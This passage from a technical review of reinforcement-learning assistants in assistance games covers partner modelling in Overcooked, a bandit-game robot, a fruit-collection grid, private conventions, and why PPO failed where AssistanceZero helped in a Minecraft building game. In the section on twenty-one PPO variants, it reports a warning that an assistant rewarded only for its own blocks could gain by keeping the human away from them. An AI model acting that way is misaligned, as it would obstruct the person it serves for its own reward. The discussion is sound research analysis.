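*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) is the closest experiment to an assistant forming beliefs about a person, though the beliefs are about a partner's abilities. Recurrent agents were trained with PPO in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players make and serve soup. The simulated partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and how fast they could serve. The agent couldn't see these speeds, but it could tell the partner which job to do. It was rewarded only for soup, apart from some extra reward for intermediate steps early in training.

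The agents did well with partners who had new combinations of speeds, and tended to give each partner the job that partner did faster. When Mon-Williams and colleagues swapped the partner halfway through an episode for one with the opposite strengths, the agent moved the new partner to the other job and soup production recovered. In a separate experiment, they removed the agent's view of the partner and varied how erratically the partner played. Agents trained with varied partners still delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with a single partner and 1.08 for agents without memory.

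Linear probes could decode the partner's speeds from the hidden state, and they became more accurate as the episode went on. They were much less accurate on agents that had trained with the same variety of partners but couldn't assign the jobs. Knowing the partner's speeds was less useful to those agents, and their hidden states held less information about them, much as irrelevant variables faded from memory in the mazes.

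Oddly, probes decoded partner speeds better from the hidden states of agents trained with only one partner than from those of agents that couldn't assign jobs, even though the single-partner agents had never needed to tell partners apart. Evidently, an agent's hidden state picks up some of this information just from watching a partner move, so the effect of training should be measured by the difference between conditions. The study also probes for ability, which differs from a goal because slow and fast partners want the same soup. An agent that misjudges a partner's speed wastes some time but still works toward the right goal.

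Few studies of this kind concern goals. The experiments with MeLIBA, a method for learning beliefs about other agents, include a probe of RL² hidden states. No published experiment appears to change a trained assistant's stored belief about a human's goal and check whether its help changes too. As a related step for future work, Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest starting an agent with the hidden state from an earlier episode to see whether it adapts faster to the same partner.

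In the colour game, one could test for a stored belief about the human's goal by recording the assistant's hidden state after a human has stepped twice toward red, copying it into a fresh game in which the human wants blue, and letting that human take one step toward blue. An assistant that uses its stored belief should assign red a probability of 0.88 and collect it, while one that reacts only to the latest step would collect blue. Repeating the test with a hidden state from an untrained network would show how much of the effect comes from training.

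## Where have assistants trained end to end worked?

Researchers have trained useful assistants on reward alone in small simulated games, and one also raised the scores of people who had never played with it before. The two main experiments date from 2019. Chan and colleagues trained their assistant with a fixed program in the person's place. Woodward, Finn and Hausman, in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained theirs alongside a second neural network that learned the person's part.

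### Helping someone who is still learning

The bandit game in the paper by Chan and colleagues has four arms and lasts 50 rounds. Each arm pays 1 point with a fixed probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 at the start, and otherwise nothing. In each round the person suggests an arm, the robot pulls that arm or a different one, and only the person sees the payoff. The best of the four arms pays off 80% of the time on average, so always pulling it earns about 40 points, while random play earns about 25.

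An explicit belief is awkward here because the person's next suggestion depends on what they currently think of each arm, so the robot would need a probability distribution over the person's beliefs. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Lawrence Chan explains that the planners of the time tracked such distributions explicitly and performed very badly as the distributions grew. He instead used a recurrent network of gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM. In each round, the network takes in the robot's last pull and the person's latest suggestion, and outputs a probability for each arm. He trained it with PPO for 100 iterations of 5,000 simulated games each.

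Chan and colleagues simulated six types of people. Five learned the payoffs, each with a different strategy, and the sixth already knew them but occasionally chose at random. Chan and colleagues trained a network for each type, then tested every network with all six. The table gives the average change in total reward when the robot joins in.

| Person's strategy | Robot trained with this strategy | Robot trained with the informed person |
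|---|---|---|
| Mostly picks the arm with the best record (ε-greedy) | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an arm that just paid, otherwise switches (win-stay-lose-shift) | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as it seems likely to be best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms with a good or a short record, with some noise (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal play (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |
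| Already knows the payoffs | +1.46 | +1.46 |

With the right human model, the robot helped all four of the weaker learners. It helped the win-stay-lose-shift person most, reducing their regret (the shortfall from always pulling the best arm) from about 7.3 to 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy without a robot. Alone, this person plays poorly because they drop a good arm after one unlucky pull. But because they repeat an arm if it paid off and switch if it didn't, the robot can work out every payoff from their suggestions and play as if it had seen them.

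A person whose choices reveal little is hard to help, even if they play well. Chan and colleagues derived a lower bound on the information the robot needs from those choices. When each of four arms is equally likely to be the best, the robot needs at least 0.8 bits to pick the best one with at most a 10% chance of error. In their simulations, regret with a robot's help tended to be lower when a strategy's first five choices revealed more about the best arm (a correlation of −0.82).

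Training did not find the best policy for assisting the Gittins player. The robot could have matched that player exactly by pulling whatever they suggested, but the trained network did 0.71 points worse. Chan also ran a standard POMDP solver for hours, which confirmed that PPO had found optimal policies in some of the environments. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, he wishes the published paper had included more of these checks. He describes the network as tracking the hidden state implicitly, and the evidence for that is its score.

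In another version, the robot moves first in each round and either pulls an arm or lets the person choose. It can learn about the person only by letting them choose. Through training, the robot developed a routine that nobody had programmed. It first pulls the arms evenly so the person can find out what each is worth. It then lets the person choose, watches what they pick, and pulls the arm they seem to prefer for the rest of the game. A robot trained with the informed person skips the first stage because that person already knows what the arms are worth.

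### The cost of a wrong human model

The right-hand column of the table shows results with a robot that assumes the person already knows the payoffs. Four of the five learners did worse with this robot than with no robot. A learner's early suggestions are partly guesses, and a robot that treats them as informed choices settles on an arm too soon. The pair can then get stuck on a worse arm, because the person sees payoffs only from the arms the robot pulls.

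Chan and colleagues measured this overconfidence separately by computing an explicit posterior over the payoffs after five of the person's choices. When the posterior assumed that the person already knew the payoffs, it gave the true payoffs a lower density than the prior did for three of the five learners, so watching those three left the robot further from the truth, on average, than watching nobody. An explicit goal belief therefore does not protect an assistant from the effects of a wrong human model.

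Some wrong human models do less harm than others. A robot trained with the ε-greedy person helped all four weaker learners by between 0.33 and 2.13 points, and the informed person by 0.24. A robot trained with the Gittins player helped only the upper-credible-limit learner and hurt the informed person by 3.09 points. Chan and colleagues left open what makes one human model transfer better than another. All the people in their experiments were simulated, and Chan later said that the setting may be too simple to be interesting and that the paper needed a test on real human data.

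### Training both sides together

Woodward and colleagues trained an assistant together with a "principal", a second agent that stands in for the person, instead of writing a human model by hand. Both agents start in the centre of a 5 × 5 grid with ten objects of two kinds, and only the principal's input shows which kind to collect. An agent picks up an object by stepping on it, and both agents then get +1 for the right kind or −1 for the wrong kind. The game ends after ten steps. During the game the assistant sees the grid but not the rewards.

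Each agent has a 50-unit LSTM and learns by recurrent Q-learning, as in the maze experiments. The training objective has no term for naming the goal. Woodward and colleagues trained ten pairs on 15 million games each and tested every pair on 100 new layouts. They also trained a principal on its own, an assistant that sees the goal, and an assistant that cannot remember the principal's earlier moves because it has a feed-forward network instead of the LSTM.

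| Average joint reward | Principal alone | With assistant, no memory | With recurrent assistant | With assistant that sees the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal moves freely | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Each principal move costs 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

When moving carries no penalty, the principal collects most of the objects itself, and the assistant adds 0.6 of a possible 0.9 points. When moving carries a high penalty, the assistant adds 2.4 of a possible 2.8 points, and its pickups account for 3.2 of the 3.6 points scored. The principal then moves just enough to show the goal. In some games it doesn't move at all, and the assistant infers the goal from that.

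The assistant without memory learned to avoid objects in the free-movement game. It moved on 80% of steps but never picked anything up. If the two kinds of object are equally common, an assistant that can't tell which kind is wanted gains nothing on average by collecting, and it may take a correct object that the principal was about to collect. An assistant needs memory to use the principal's first moves later, so this comparison is good evidence that the recurrent assistant relies on what it has seen the principal do.

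### Watching, waiting and asking

In a harder version, Woodward and colleagues let each agent see only one cell in every direction and placed the objects around the edge of the grid. The assistant learned to walk with the principal until the principal's movement revealed the goal, and then collected objects on its own. The pairs scored 4.7, of which the assistant earned 1.9.

Another version takes place in a small L-shaped corridor with one object. In half the games the assistant also sees the goal, and the principal can't tell which games those are. The principal loses 0.1 reward per step, so always volunteering the answer would be wasteful. The agents learned to ask and answer through movement. An assistant that doesn't know the goal asks by stepping into the principal's view. The principal answers by moving until it can see the object, then taking one more step toward it only if the object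 is worth collecting. The assistant earned 0.5 per game, the maximum possible if half the objects are worth collecting. Only eight games exist and the agents had trained on all of them, so the experiment shows that reward alone can produce questions but gives little evidence about new situations.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, the 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues that reduces assistance to a POMDP, explains why an ideal assistant would behave like this. It compares assistance with reward learning, in which one module works out what the person wants and a separate module acts on the answer. On the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah described a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't say whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies need the same crust, so the best plan is to make the crust, ask Alice when she gets home, and then add the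 filling. Suppose the crust takes 30 minutes, the filling and baking take 40, and Alice comes home at six. A robot that waits to ask her before starting has the pie ready at 7:10, and one that makes the crust first has it ready at 6:40. A robot that guesses can finish by six but picks the right filling only one time in three.

The other two benefits Shah described also come from combining learning with acting. An assistant asks only questions whose answers could change its plans, so it doesn't ask where Alice would want to hide if aliens landed. It can also learn by watching her in the middle of a task, for example by fetching a mixing bowl when it sees her collecting ingredients for a pie.

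Shah noted that the argument is about agents that act optimally, not how to obtain them. The trained agents provide some evidence that training can produce such behavior, since they learned from reward to ask when unsure and to watch before acting. The fruit game has no equivalent of the crust, because the assistant can't collect anything that is right under both goals. The closest match is the start of the bandit robot's routine, when it tries every arm, which is useful whichever arm turns out to be best.

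### Ten people and a trained assistant

For their test with people, Woodward and colleagues replaced the symbolic grid with small colour images of lemons and plums. Training became unstable because each network had to predict a shared reward that depended partly on a partner whose actions it couldn't observe. The researchers added a joint estimate of the pair's future reward, used only during training, so that each agent just had to learn how much its own actions mattered. After this change, 64% of training runs still failed, down from 75%.

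Ten people who didn't know the research each played 20 games with one of ten trained assistants and 20 games alone. They averaged 3.8 alone and 4.2 with the assistant, a statistically significant gain. The assistants averaged 4.6 with the principals they had trained with.

Wrong inferences account for the gap. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected only objects of the wrong kind. Without those games, the average rises to 4.7, about the same as the assistants achieved with their own principals. The averages imply that people scored only about half a point in the games with a wrong inference, though this figure is rough because of rounding. A person alone would have scored 3.8, so the average gain of 0.4 combines a larger gain in most games with a large loss in about one game in eight.

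The study is small, but it is the clearest case of an assistant trained on reward alone that transferred to people. Once the assistants had the right goal, they coordinated with people as well as with their training partners, but they had more trouble inferring the goal from a person's moves.

### Why partners who train together develop private conventions

Woodward and colleagues attribute the wrong inferences to co-adaptation, meaning that each agent had learned the other's habits. Some of those habits are conventions. Following the philosopher David Lewis, the 2026 paper *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* describes a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with several workable solutions, such as which side of the road to drive on. The paper traces the problem in learned agents to Hanabi, a cooperative card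 game in which policies that score well together fail with partners from separate training runs.

Suppose that in the three-colour game the human is also a network, trained together with the assistant. The two could settle on a code in which a first step up means red, a step left means blue and a step right means green. There are six such codes, and each earns full reward when both players use it, so the random start of training decides which one a pair adopts. Neither player can then gain by changing code alone. An assistant paired with a human network from another run reads one colour in three correctly on average. Its average score falls from +1 to −1/3, the same as if it collected at random.

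In the narrow-view version of the fruit game, the two agents learned a convention of this kind, though not about the goal. They tended to take the same first step in every game, and the direction differed between training runs. Moving together keeps them in sight of each other. If a new partner moves in the opposite direction, the agents are two cells apart after one move and can't see each other.

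Shah says in the TalkRL interview that self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, works differently in competition and cooperation. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the opponent can exploit any weakness, so training pushes the agent to fix it. In a cooperative game, once a pair earns the maximum reward, training no longer pushes it to change, even if either agent would play badly with anyone else.

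Experiments in the cooking game Overcooked support this explanation. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with themselves. When paired with a model that imitates human players, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that model. Games with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes agents that put an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal. When paired with a new partner who didn't know the signal, they stalled completely or kept delivering the wrong recipe.

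Signals are safer when they also have a practical effect of their own. Woodward and colleagues gave their agents no message channel, hoping that physical moves would carry over to people. A person who wants lemons will walk toward them however the assistant interprets it, and most of the assistants' inferences about people were correct. A principal standing still is riskier evidence, since a person may pause for reasons unrelated to the fruit.

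Training with a fixed human model, as in the bandit study, rules out private codes because the simulated person never adapts to the assistant. However, the simulated person also can't learn to teach, and any error in the model can mislead the assistant.

Woodward and colleagues proposed training an assistant with a population of partners, so that no single code would work with all of them. How well this works depends on which partners are in the population. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to cook tomato soup. Onion soup is more efficient in that kitchen, so all the partners in the training pool cook it, and an assistant trained with them spoils the person's soup. Training with partners who make onion soup in different ways doesn't prepare an assistant for someone with a different goal. *Unifying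 Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the partners and the kitchens during training. Its agents outperformed earlier methods on the five original Overcooked layouts when paired with imitations of human players.

### What made these games learnable

The assistants in these studies had little to infer. The fruit game has two goals, so one informative move can identify the right one. The bandit has infinitely many possible payoffs, but the robot mainly needs to know which of four arms is best. Laidlaw and colleagues say that earlier small-scale assistance games had around ten or fewer goals, and that most of these games took place in small grid worlds.

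Reward also followed inference quickly. In the fruit game, an assistant that reads the principal's first step correctly has up to nine steps left to use that knowledge, and each pickup immediately earns or loses a point. The bandit lasts 50 rounds, but every pull has its own payoff. Neither task requires the learning algorithm to connect a clue with a reward that arrives hundreds of steps later.

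Early mistakes also did little harm. If the two kinds of fruit are equally common, an untrained assistant that collects at random scores zero on average, so any slight tendency to follow the principal's lead raises its score immediately. The bandit robot must pull an arm every round, so it can't learn to do nothing, and copying the person's suggestion is a safe starting point. In the three-colour game, by contrast, training first teaches the assistant to stop collecting. A Minecraft assistant has the same early disadvantage, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses. Recurrent PPO learned to build almost nothing in that setting.

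## Why did PPO fail to produce a helpful assistant in Minecraft?

Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because the reward was too noisy to teach an assistant what the person wants and how to help at the same time. Their experiments show that the training signal was the obstacle, since a recurrent network with the same layers learned to help when they trained it differently. But the successful method differs from PPO in several ways, and the experiments don't isolate which one mattered.

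### The building game

In the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, a human and an assistant build a house in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. The goal θ is a complete plan of the house, and only the human sees it. Laidlaw and colleagues took the plans from an existing dataset of houses built by study participants, shrank some of the larger ones to fit, and kept a separate set for testing.

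A game lasts up to 1,500 steps. At each step a player can do nothing, move one cell, place a block or break one. Counting every location and block type separately, there are over 20,000 actions, though most are out of reach at any given moment. Both players score +1 when either of them places or breaks a block correctly, and −1 when either does so incorrectly. (The paper's formula for this has its sign reversed, but the text is clear.) The reward for placing wood where the plan calls for stone is ambiguous, because this rule implies −1 but the paper's appendix gives 0.

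The human model is a network that imitates recordings of five people playing 18 games. Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant with this model in 1,000 games on houses the assistant had never seen. They measured how much of the house was complete at the end, how many blocks the human model placed or broke, and how much of the house the assistant built. This last figure is negative if the assistant does more damage than good.

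| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Recurrent PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| … and with reward for its own actions only | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| … and with a block-placing loss | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search at test time | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

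The recurrent PPO assistant does not help the human model, and the best PPO assistant saves it nine actions out of 200. AssistanceZero saves it 42. With AssistanceZero, the human model builds about 53% of the house, down from about 71%, so the assistant mostly takes over work that the human would otherwise have done.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a PPO agent that could see the house plan, and it finished 96% of a house within five minutes, compared with an average of 42% for human players in the same time. The difficulty of moving around and choosing among thousands of actions therefore doesn't explain why PPO assistants failed. When the plan was hidden and the reward was shared, they stood still, wandered about, or kept placing and breaking the same block, a cycle in which the rewards cancel out.

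### Twenty-one versions of PPO

Laidlaw and colleagues tried several changes to get PPO to act. One was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because such an assistant gains from keeping the human away from its blocks. Another was to add a block-placing loss, which compares the type of each block the assistant places with the type the plan has in that cell. This loss fades to zero over the first two million training steps. Because it uses the true plan, even the best PPO assistant learned partly from privileged information.

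They also added a goal-prediction head, trained to predict the block type in every cell. Five pairs of versions in the paper's appendix differ only in whether they have this loss:

| Other settings | Built by assistant, no goal-prediction loss | With goal-prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, own reward, block-placing loss | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| No memory, own reward | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| No memory, shared reward, block-placing loss | 0.3% | −3.0% |
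| Memory, own reward, block-placing loss | 0.0% | −1.1% |
| Memory, shared reward, block-placing loss | −0.6% | −0.3% |

The goal-prediction head didn't help PPO in Minecraft. Adding it to the version that worked best cut the assistant's contribution by more than half.

The appendix doesn't fully match the main results. The version without memory that earns reward only for its own actions builds 3.5% of the house in the main results but 0.0% in the appendix. The appendix has no entry for plain PPO, with or without memory, because every version there includes at least one of the added losses or the changed reward. Only the 7.2% result appears in both places. The steady climb from 0.0% to 7.2% in the main results is therefore less reliable than it looks. The overall failure is still clear, because only two of the 21 versions in the appendix built more than 1% of the house.

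PPO seems to have gained little from memory. Removing it raised PPO's share from 0.0% to 2.2% in the main results and from 0.0% to 7.2% in its best setting. But across all ten pairs of versions that differ only in memory, the one without memory did better in five and worse in five. The worst result, −14.4%, came from a version without memory that also lacked PPO's entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the choice of actions varied.

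AssistanceZero depends on memory. In a separate set of tests, the full method built 25.2% of the house, compared with −0.6% without memory. Laidlaw and colleagues expected this because the goal is hidden. The result is still a little puzzling, because the game's input already includes a record of the past. For each cell, the network receives the current block and the identity of whoever last placed or broke a block there, so a half-built house contains much of what the human has done. The current state leaves out the order of those actions and the human's path. Removing memory also removes two of the network's eight main layers, so the smaller network could explain some of the loss.

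### What AssistanceZero does differently

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by searching through possible moves and training a network on the results. The search needs the outcome and reward of each move. Both depend on the hidden goal, so the assistant's network learns to predict them. One output gives the probability of each of the ten block types for every cell, and another gives probabilities for the human's next action. Both outputs are trained on recorded games labeled with the true plan and the human's actual actions.

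Before acting in training, the assistant runs 100 simulations. Each one starts from the current history, tries an assistant action, draws a human action from the predicted probabilities and works out the new state. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted goals:

R̂ = Σ_θ p̂(θ | h) × R(s, a, u; θ)

Here p̂ is the network's predicted distribution over goals, a is the human's action and u is the assistant's. A placement's reward depends only on the cell it fills, so the cell-by-cell probabilities are enough to compute this average. For the human's part of the reward, the search uses the network's prediction after the simulated human action, since that action is evidence about the goal. The search tries promising actions more often, and the number of times it tries each action becomes the training target for the policy output.

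The goal predictor tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the predictions the network made when it originally played each game. Without the penalty, the assistant built 18.1% instead of 25.2%, but each figure has a margin of about five points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Sixteen people then built houses under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with the human expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert.

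With search switched off at test time, the policy output alone builds 27.3%, as much as with search (the last number in the table of main results). Used this way, it works like any end-to-end recurrent policy. Weights that make a recurrent network helpful in this game therefore exist, and PPO didn't find them. Similarly, in the 50-arm bandit, the RL² architecture could copy a strategy that it failed to learn from reward. The 27.3% isn't an upper limit, since the human expert was considerably more helpful.

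### How noisy was the reward?

Laidlaw and colleagues say the assistant's reward is noisy because the assistant shares the reward for everything the human does, and because a sensible action still loses a point when the guess it was based on is wrong. They add that long games make the noise worse.

Working alone, the human model places or breaks 200 blocks in up to 1,500 steps, or about one every seven or eight steps. Training uses a discount factor of 0.95, so a reward 14 steps away counts for about half and one 100 steps away for less than 1%. If the human's rewards come at random moments at this rate, a rough estimate of the standard deviation of their discounted total is 1.1, about the reward the assistant gets for one correct block.

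If the evidence makes it 60% likely that stone belongs in a certain cell, placing stone there earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, but each attempt yields either +1 or −1. To distinguish 0.2 from zero by two standard errors, a learner needs about 220 attempts at choices like this if it receives the shared reward, or about 100 if it receives only the reward for its own blocks. Removing the human's rewards therefore roughly halves the data required. That helps, but one wouldn't expect it to turn a useless assistant into a good one, and even with this change, none of the five recurrent versions built more than 0.8% of the house.

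So the human's share of the reward was probably not the main obstacle. The length of the game probably wasn't either, since rewards more than a hundred steps ahead hardly count, and AssistanceZero uses the same discount factor. Noise from uncertainty about the goal is a more likely cause. AssistanceZero removes this noise by averaging over the possible goals. If its predictor gives stone a probability of 60%, the search assigns placing stone an expected reward of 0.2 without trying it.

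The claim that PPO failed because it had to learn prediction and action at once is harder to judge. The goal-prediction loss tested this directly, since PPO then learned prediction from labels and only action from reward, and it did no better. But Laidlaw and colleagues don't describe feeding the predictions back into the choice of action, so the loss could help only by shaping the layers that both outputs share. The predictor may also have overfitted to recent houses, as AssistanceZero's did, because only about eleven of the 256 games in each round of PPO training started with a new house. Laidlaw and colleagues don't make clear whether PPO's version of the loss included the penalty against drift.

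### Learning to do nothing

As in the three-colour game, an assistant can learn to do nothing even when the reward has no noise, because most of its early blocks are wrong and building loses points on average. Laidlaw and colleagues describe this loss as the clearest signal that PPO receives early on. They therefore give two explanations, that the reward varies too much and that the average reward for building starts below zero. More data would average out the variation, but building would still lose points on average until the assistant could tell good placements from bad ones.

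Once the assistant stops building, it collects almost no data on when building earns reward, as also happens to PPO assistants in ColorGrid. PPO's entropy bonus is meant to protect against this, but it starts very high and shrinks to almost nothing over the first two million steps, about 40% of training. The block-placing loss, which was meant to give the assistant some useful feedback even on wrongly placed blocks, fades over the same period. Adding this loss was the change that came closest to working, which fits the idea that PPO had trouble getting started.

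Idling seems to have been a risk even for an agent that played alone, could see the plan and used search. To train such an agent with AlphaZero, Laidlaw and colleagues penalized it 0.2 points for every step on which it did nothing, and ended games after 100 steps without progress. None of the PPO assistants in the appendix has such a penalty. Adding one might not have been enough, because an assistant can avoid it by walking around.

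AssistanceZero can get out of this state because its goal predictor can learn while the assistant is idle. The assistant still observes the human building, and the predictor learns from labels which plan goes with which behaviour. As the predictions improve, the search begins to find placements with positive expected reward, and the policy learns to make them. The search also keeps considering placements after the policy has stopped making them, because it picks a type of action (move, place, break) before a location and adds random exploration at both stages.

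### Did PPO simply have less data?

The two methods also differ in how they use data. PPO goes over each batch three times and then discards it, while AssistanceZero keeps its most recent 262,144 steps, draws training batches from them, and uses each step about four times on average. AssistanceZero therefore reuses data only slightly more than PPO, but its stored games cover more houses, about 430 at any moment compared with PPO's 256. This greater variety should help a goal predictor most.

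The amount of play differs more. Based on the settings in the appendix, the PPO assistant trained on 4.9 million steps, or about 3,300 full games, and AssistanceZero trained on 8.2 million steps. The PPO agent that could see the plan trained on 32 million steps, more than six times as many as the PPO assistant, which had a harder task.

How long AssistanceZero trained is also not quite certain. The software's documentation, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, gives instructions for loading an assistant saved at checkpoint 2,000, but the paper lists 500 rounds of training. Unless the code counts rounds differently, the released assistant trained for longer than the paper's settings indicate.

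More data might not have helped PPO. If the assistant stops building early in training, a longer run mostly adds games in which it does nothing. But without a longer run, it is unclear whether PPO cannot learn this game or only learns it slowly.

### The search as a teacher

A search also gives the policy a better training signal. After each action, PPO learns from one outcome, which slightly raises or lowers that action's probability. A search compares many actions at the same moment under the predicted goals, and the policy learns from the result how much weight to give each one.

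*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) tested this idea on MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. In most environments, search helped most during training, by supplying targets for the policy and producing more informative games. Searching at test time added little when the agent faced new situations, and simple, shallow searches often did as well as deep ones. Similarly, removing search at test time does not reduce AssistanceZero's performance.

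Laidlaw and colleagues' comparisons with imitation learning also suggest that the choice of training target matters. They used supervised learning on 10,000 games to train one assistant to predict the human model's next action without seeing the plan. It then acted only when its prediction was confident. Its training signal had none of the noise of a shared reward, but it built only 2.3% of the house. A second assistant started from this network and learned to imitate the expert human assistant. It built 2.9%, even though Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of settings. AssistanceZero built 26.0% in the same test, which used a stronger human model than the PPO comparison did. A clean training signal is therefore not enough, because the target also has to be the action that helps most, which is often not what a human would do next. The expert's games would have been better training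 data, but there were only nine of them.

This account completes the noise explanation. The search supplies good targets only because the goal predictor lets it calculate average rewards. The experiments can't show whether a search is necessary once those averages are available.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most obvious missing ablation is PPO with a critic that is given the plan. The critic estimates the expected reward, which PPO compares with the reward that follows each action. A good critic can remove much of the noise, because it can predict the points that the human will score anyway. Laidlaw and colleagues' critic gets only the information the assistant gets, so it has to infer the goal before it can predict the reward. It may have contributed very little, since removing the loss that trains it changed the results by about one to four points in the four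 versions where they tried this, up in two and down in two.

The critic exists only during training, so it may use information that the assistant will never have, an arrangement called asymmetric actor-critic. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect faster learning from it, in the simplified case of linear function approximators. The critic has to receive the assistant's history as well as the plan, because two games with the same plan and the same half-built house have different prospects if the assistant has worked out the plan in one and is still guessing in the other. A critic that saw only the house and the plan would give both games the same value, which biases the training. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that the critic can use any privileged signal that depends on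 the state without introducing bias. In its experiments, well-chosen partial signals matched or beat a critic that saw the full state. In the building game, such a signal might be the number of blocks still missing, which is much simpler than the whole plan.

If this version of PPO learned to help, that would strongly support the noise explanation and show that this game requires neither an explicit goal predictor nor a search. A failure would be harder to interpret. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves that, under standard computational hardness assumptions, the basic form of asymmetric actor-critic can need more data than any polynomial in the size of the problem, even when observations are reasonably informative. A perfect critic also would not remove the noise from the assistant's uncertainty about the goal, because the same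 block in the same situation is right for some plans and wrong for others, and the policy has to average over them.

A second experiment could address that noise by keeping PPO and training a goal predictor from labels alongside it. The assistant would receive the average reward of its action under the predicted goals instead of the actual reward. In the stone example, it would receive 0.2 every time rather than +1 or −1. If this worked, it would mean that the assistant needs averaged rewards but not search.

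One could test whether PPO gets stuck in inaction by starting it from AssistanceZero's finished policy, with the entropy bonus at its small final value so that it doesn't undo what the network has learned. If the assistant kept building a quarter of the house, PPO's signal would be good enough to maintain a helpful policy, and the problem would be reaching one. If the assistant went back to doing nothing, the problem would be the signal itself. It would be sensible to give all of these runs equal training budgets.

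### Follow-up work

No published study appears to have run any of these experiments in the building game or repeated the original comparison with PPO. Recent theory on assistance games doesn't answer the question either. The learning algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues run in time polynomial in the number of hidden states, which is impractical with more than 10^400 possible houses. Lazarski and Fisac exactly solve certain games in which one human action can be enough to identify the goal, but they compare their robot only with one that treats the human as an expert working alone, not with PPO.

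Some newer systems give a reinforcement-learning policy an explicit belief as input, which the PPO versions in Minecraft lacked. *More Than Irrational* (2025) trains an assistant with PPO on a belief about the user's mental state and limitations. The policy chooses only whether to do nothing, suggest an action or give a memory hint, and fixed rules fill in the content. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), a person and a machine control the same device. The policy receives a probability for each possible goal and outputs the degree of assistance as a number from 0 to 1. Both tasks are much easier for PPO-style training than choosing among 20,000 actions, so these systems can't show whether an explicit belief would have been enough in Minecraft.

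Gensyn, a company that runs a distributed computing network, presents a public Minecraft demo in *Introducing BlockAssist*, in which an assistant based on AssistanceZero retrains on recordings of its user's games. Gensyn reports no measurements of how much the assistant helps. Laidlaw and colleagues have released their code with documented training commands for the human models, AssistanceZero and the imitation assistants, but not for the PPO assistant. Anyone who wants to repeat the comparison has to reconstruct the PPO run from the settings in the paper's appendix.

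## Does it help to train the policy to predict the goal as well?

Training the policy to predict the goal helps when reward alone hasn't taught the network to keep track of the goal and the assistant can already earn some reward by acting. When early attempts to help lose reward on average, a goal-prediction loss has helped little by itself. A separate network that is trained only to predict the goal, and passes what it has learned to the policy, has done better than a goal-prediction output added to the policy's own network. Most of this evidence comes from agents that infer a task from their own rewards, and very little comes from assistants that infer a person's goal from the person's actions.

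### What the extra loss teaches

*ColorGrid* (2025), the source of the game that the three-colour example simplifies, adds the true goal to PPO's loss as a label:

L = L_PPO − κ Σᵢ cᵢ log ĉᵢ

Here ĉᵢ is the probability that the goal-prediction head assigns to colour i, and cᵢ is 1 for the true goal colour and 0 for the others. The constant κ sets how much prediction counts relative to reward. The sum is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the head assigns the true colour a high probability.

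Each label names one colour, but the head learns to output probabilities. After one human step toward red, red is the goal in 80% of training games, and blue and green in 10% each. The head's average loss is lowest, at 0.64, when it outputs these probabilities. If it gave each colour one third regardless of the step, its loss would be 1.10. The prediction loss therefore trains the network to use the human's step even if the assistant stands still all game.

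*Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference* (Humplik, Galashov and colleagues, 2019) relies on the fact that the true task in each simulated game is an exact sample from the posterior given the game's history, which is also what makes reward training Bayesian in theory. PPO discards games played by earlier versions of the policy, but a predictor can still learn from them because the posterior doesn't depend on the policy. With an assistant, this works only while the human model stays fixed. If the human is a second network that is still learning, its old games link goals to behavior that has since changed.

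### Where the prediction goes

In the simplest arrangement, a shared head, the goal prediction affects only the layers it shares with the choice of action. Training those layers to predict the goal teaches the memory to keep evidence that it might lose if trained on reward alone. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses shared heads for this purpose, on the grounds that information about teammates may not directly influence an agent's reward. But a shared head can't teach the assistant what to do with the goal. Even if the memory gives red a probability of 0.80, the layers that choose the action must still learn from reward to collect red blocks in that case.

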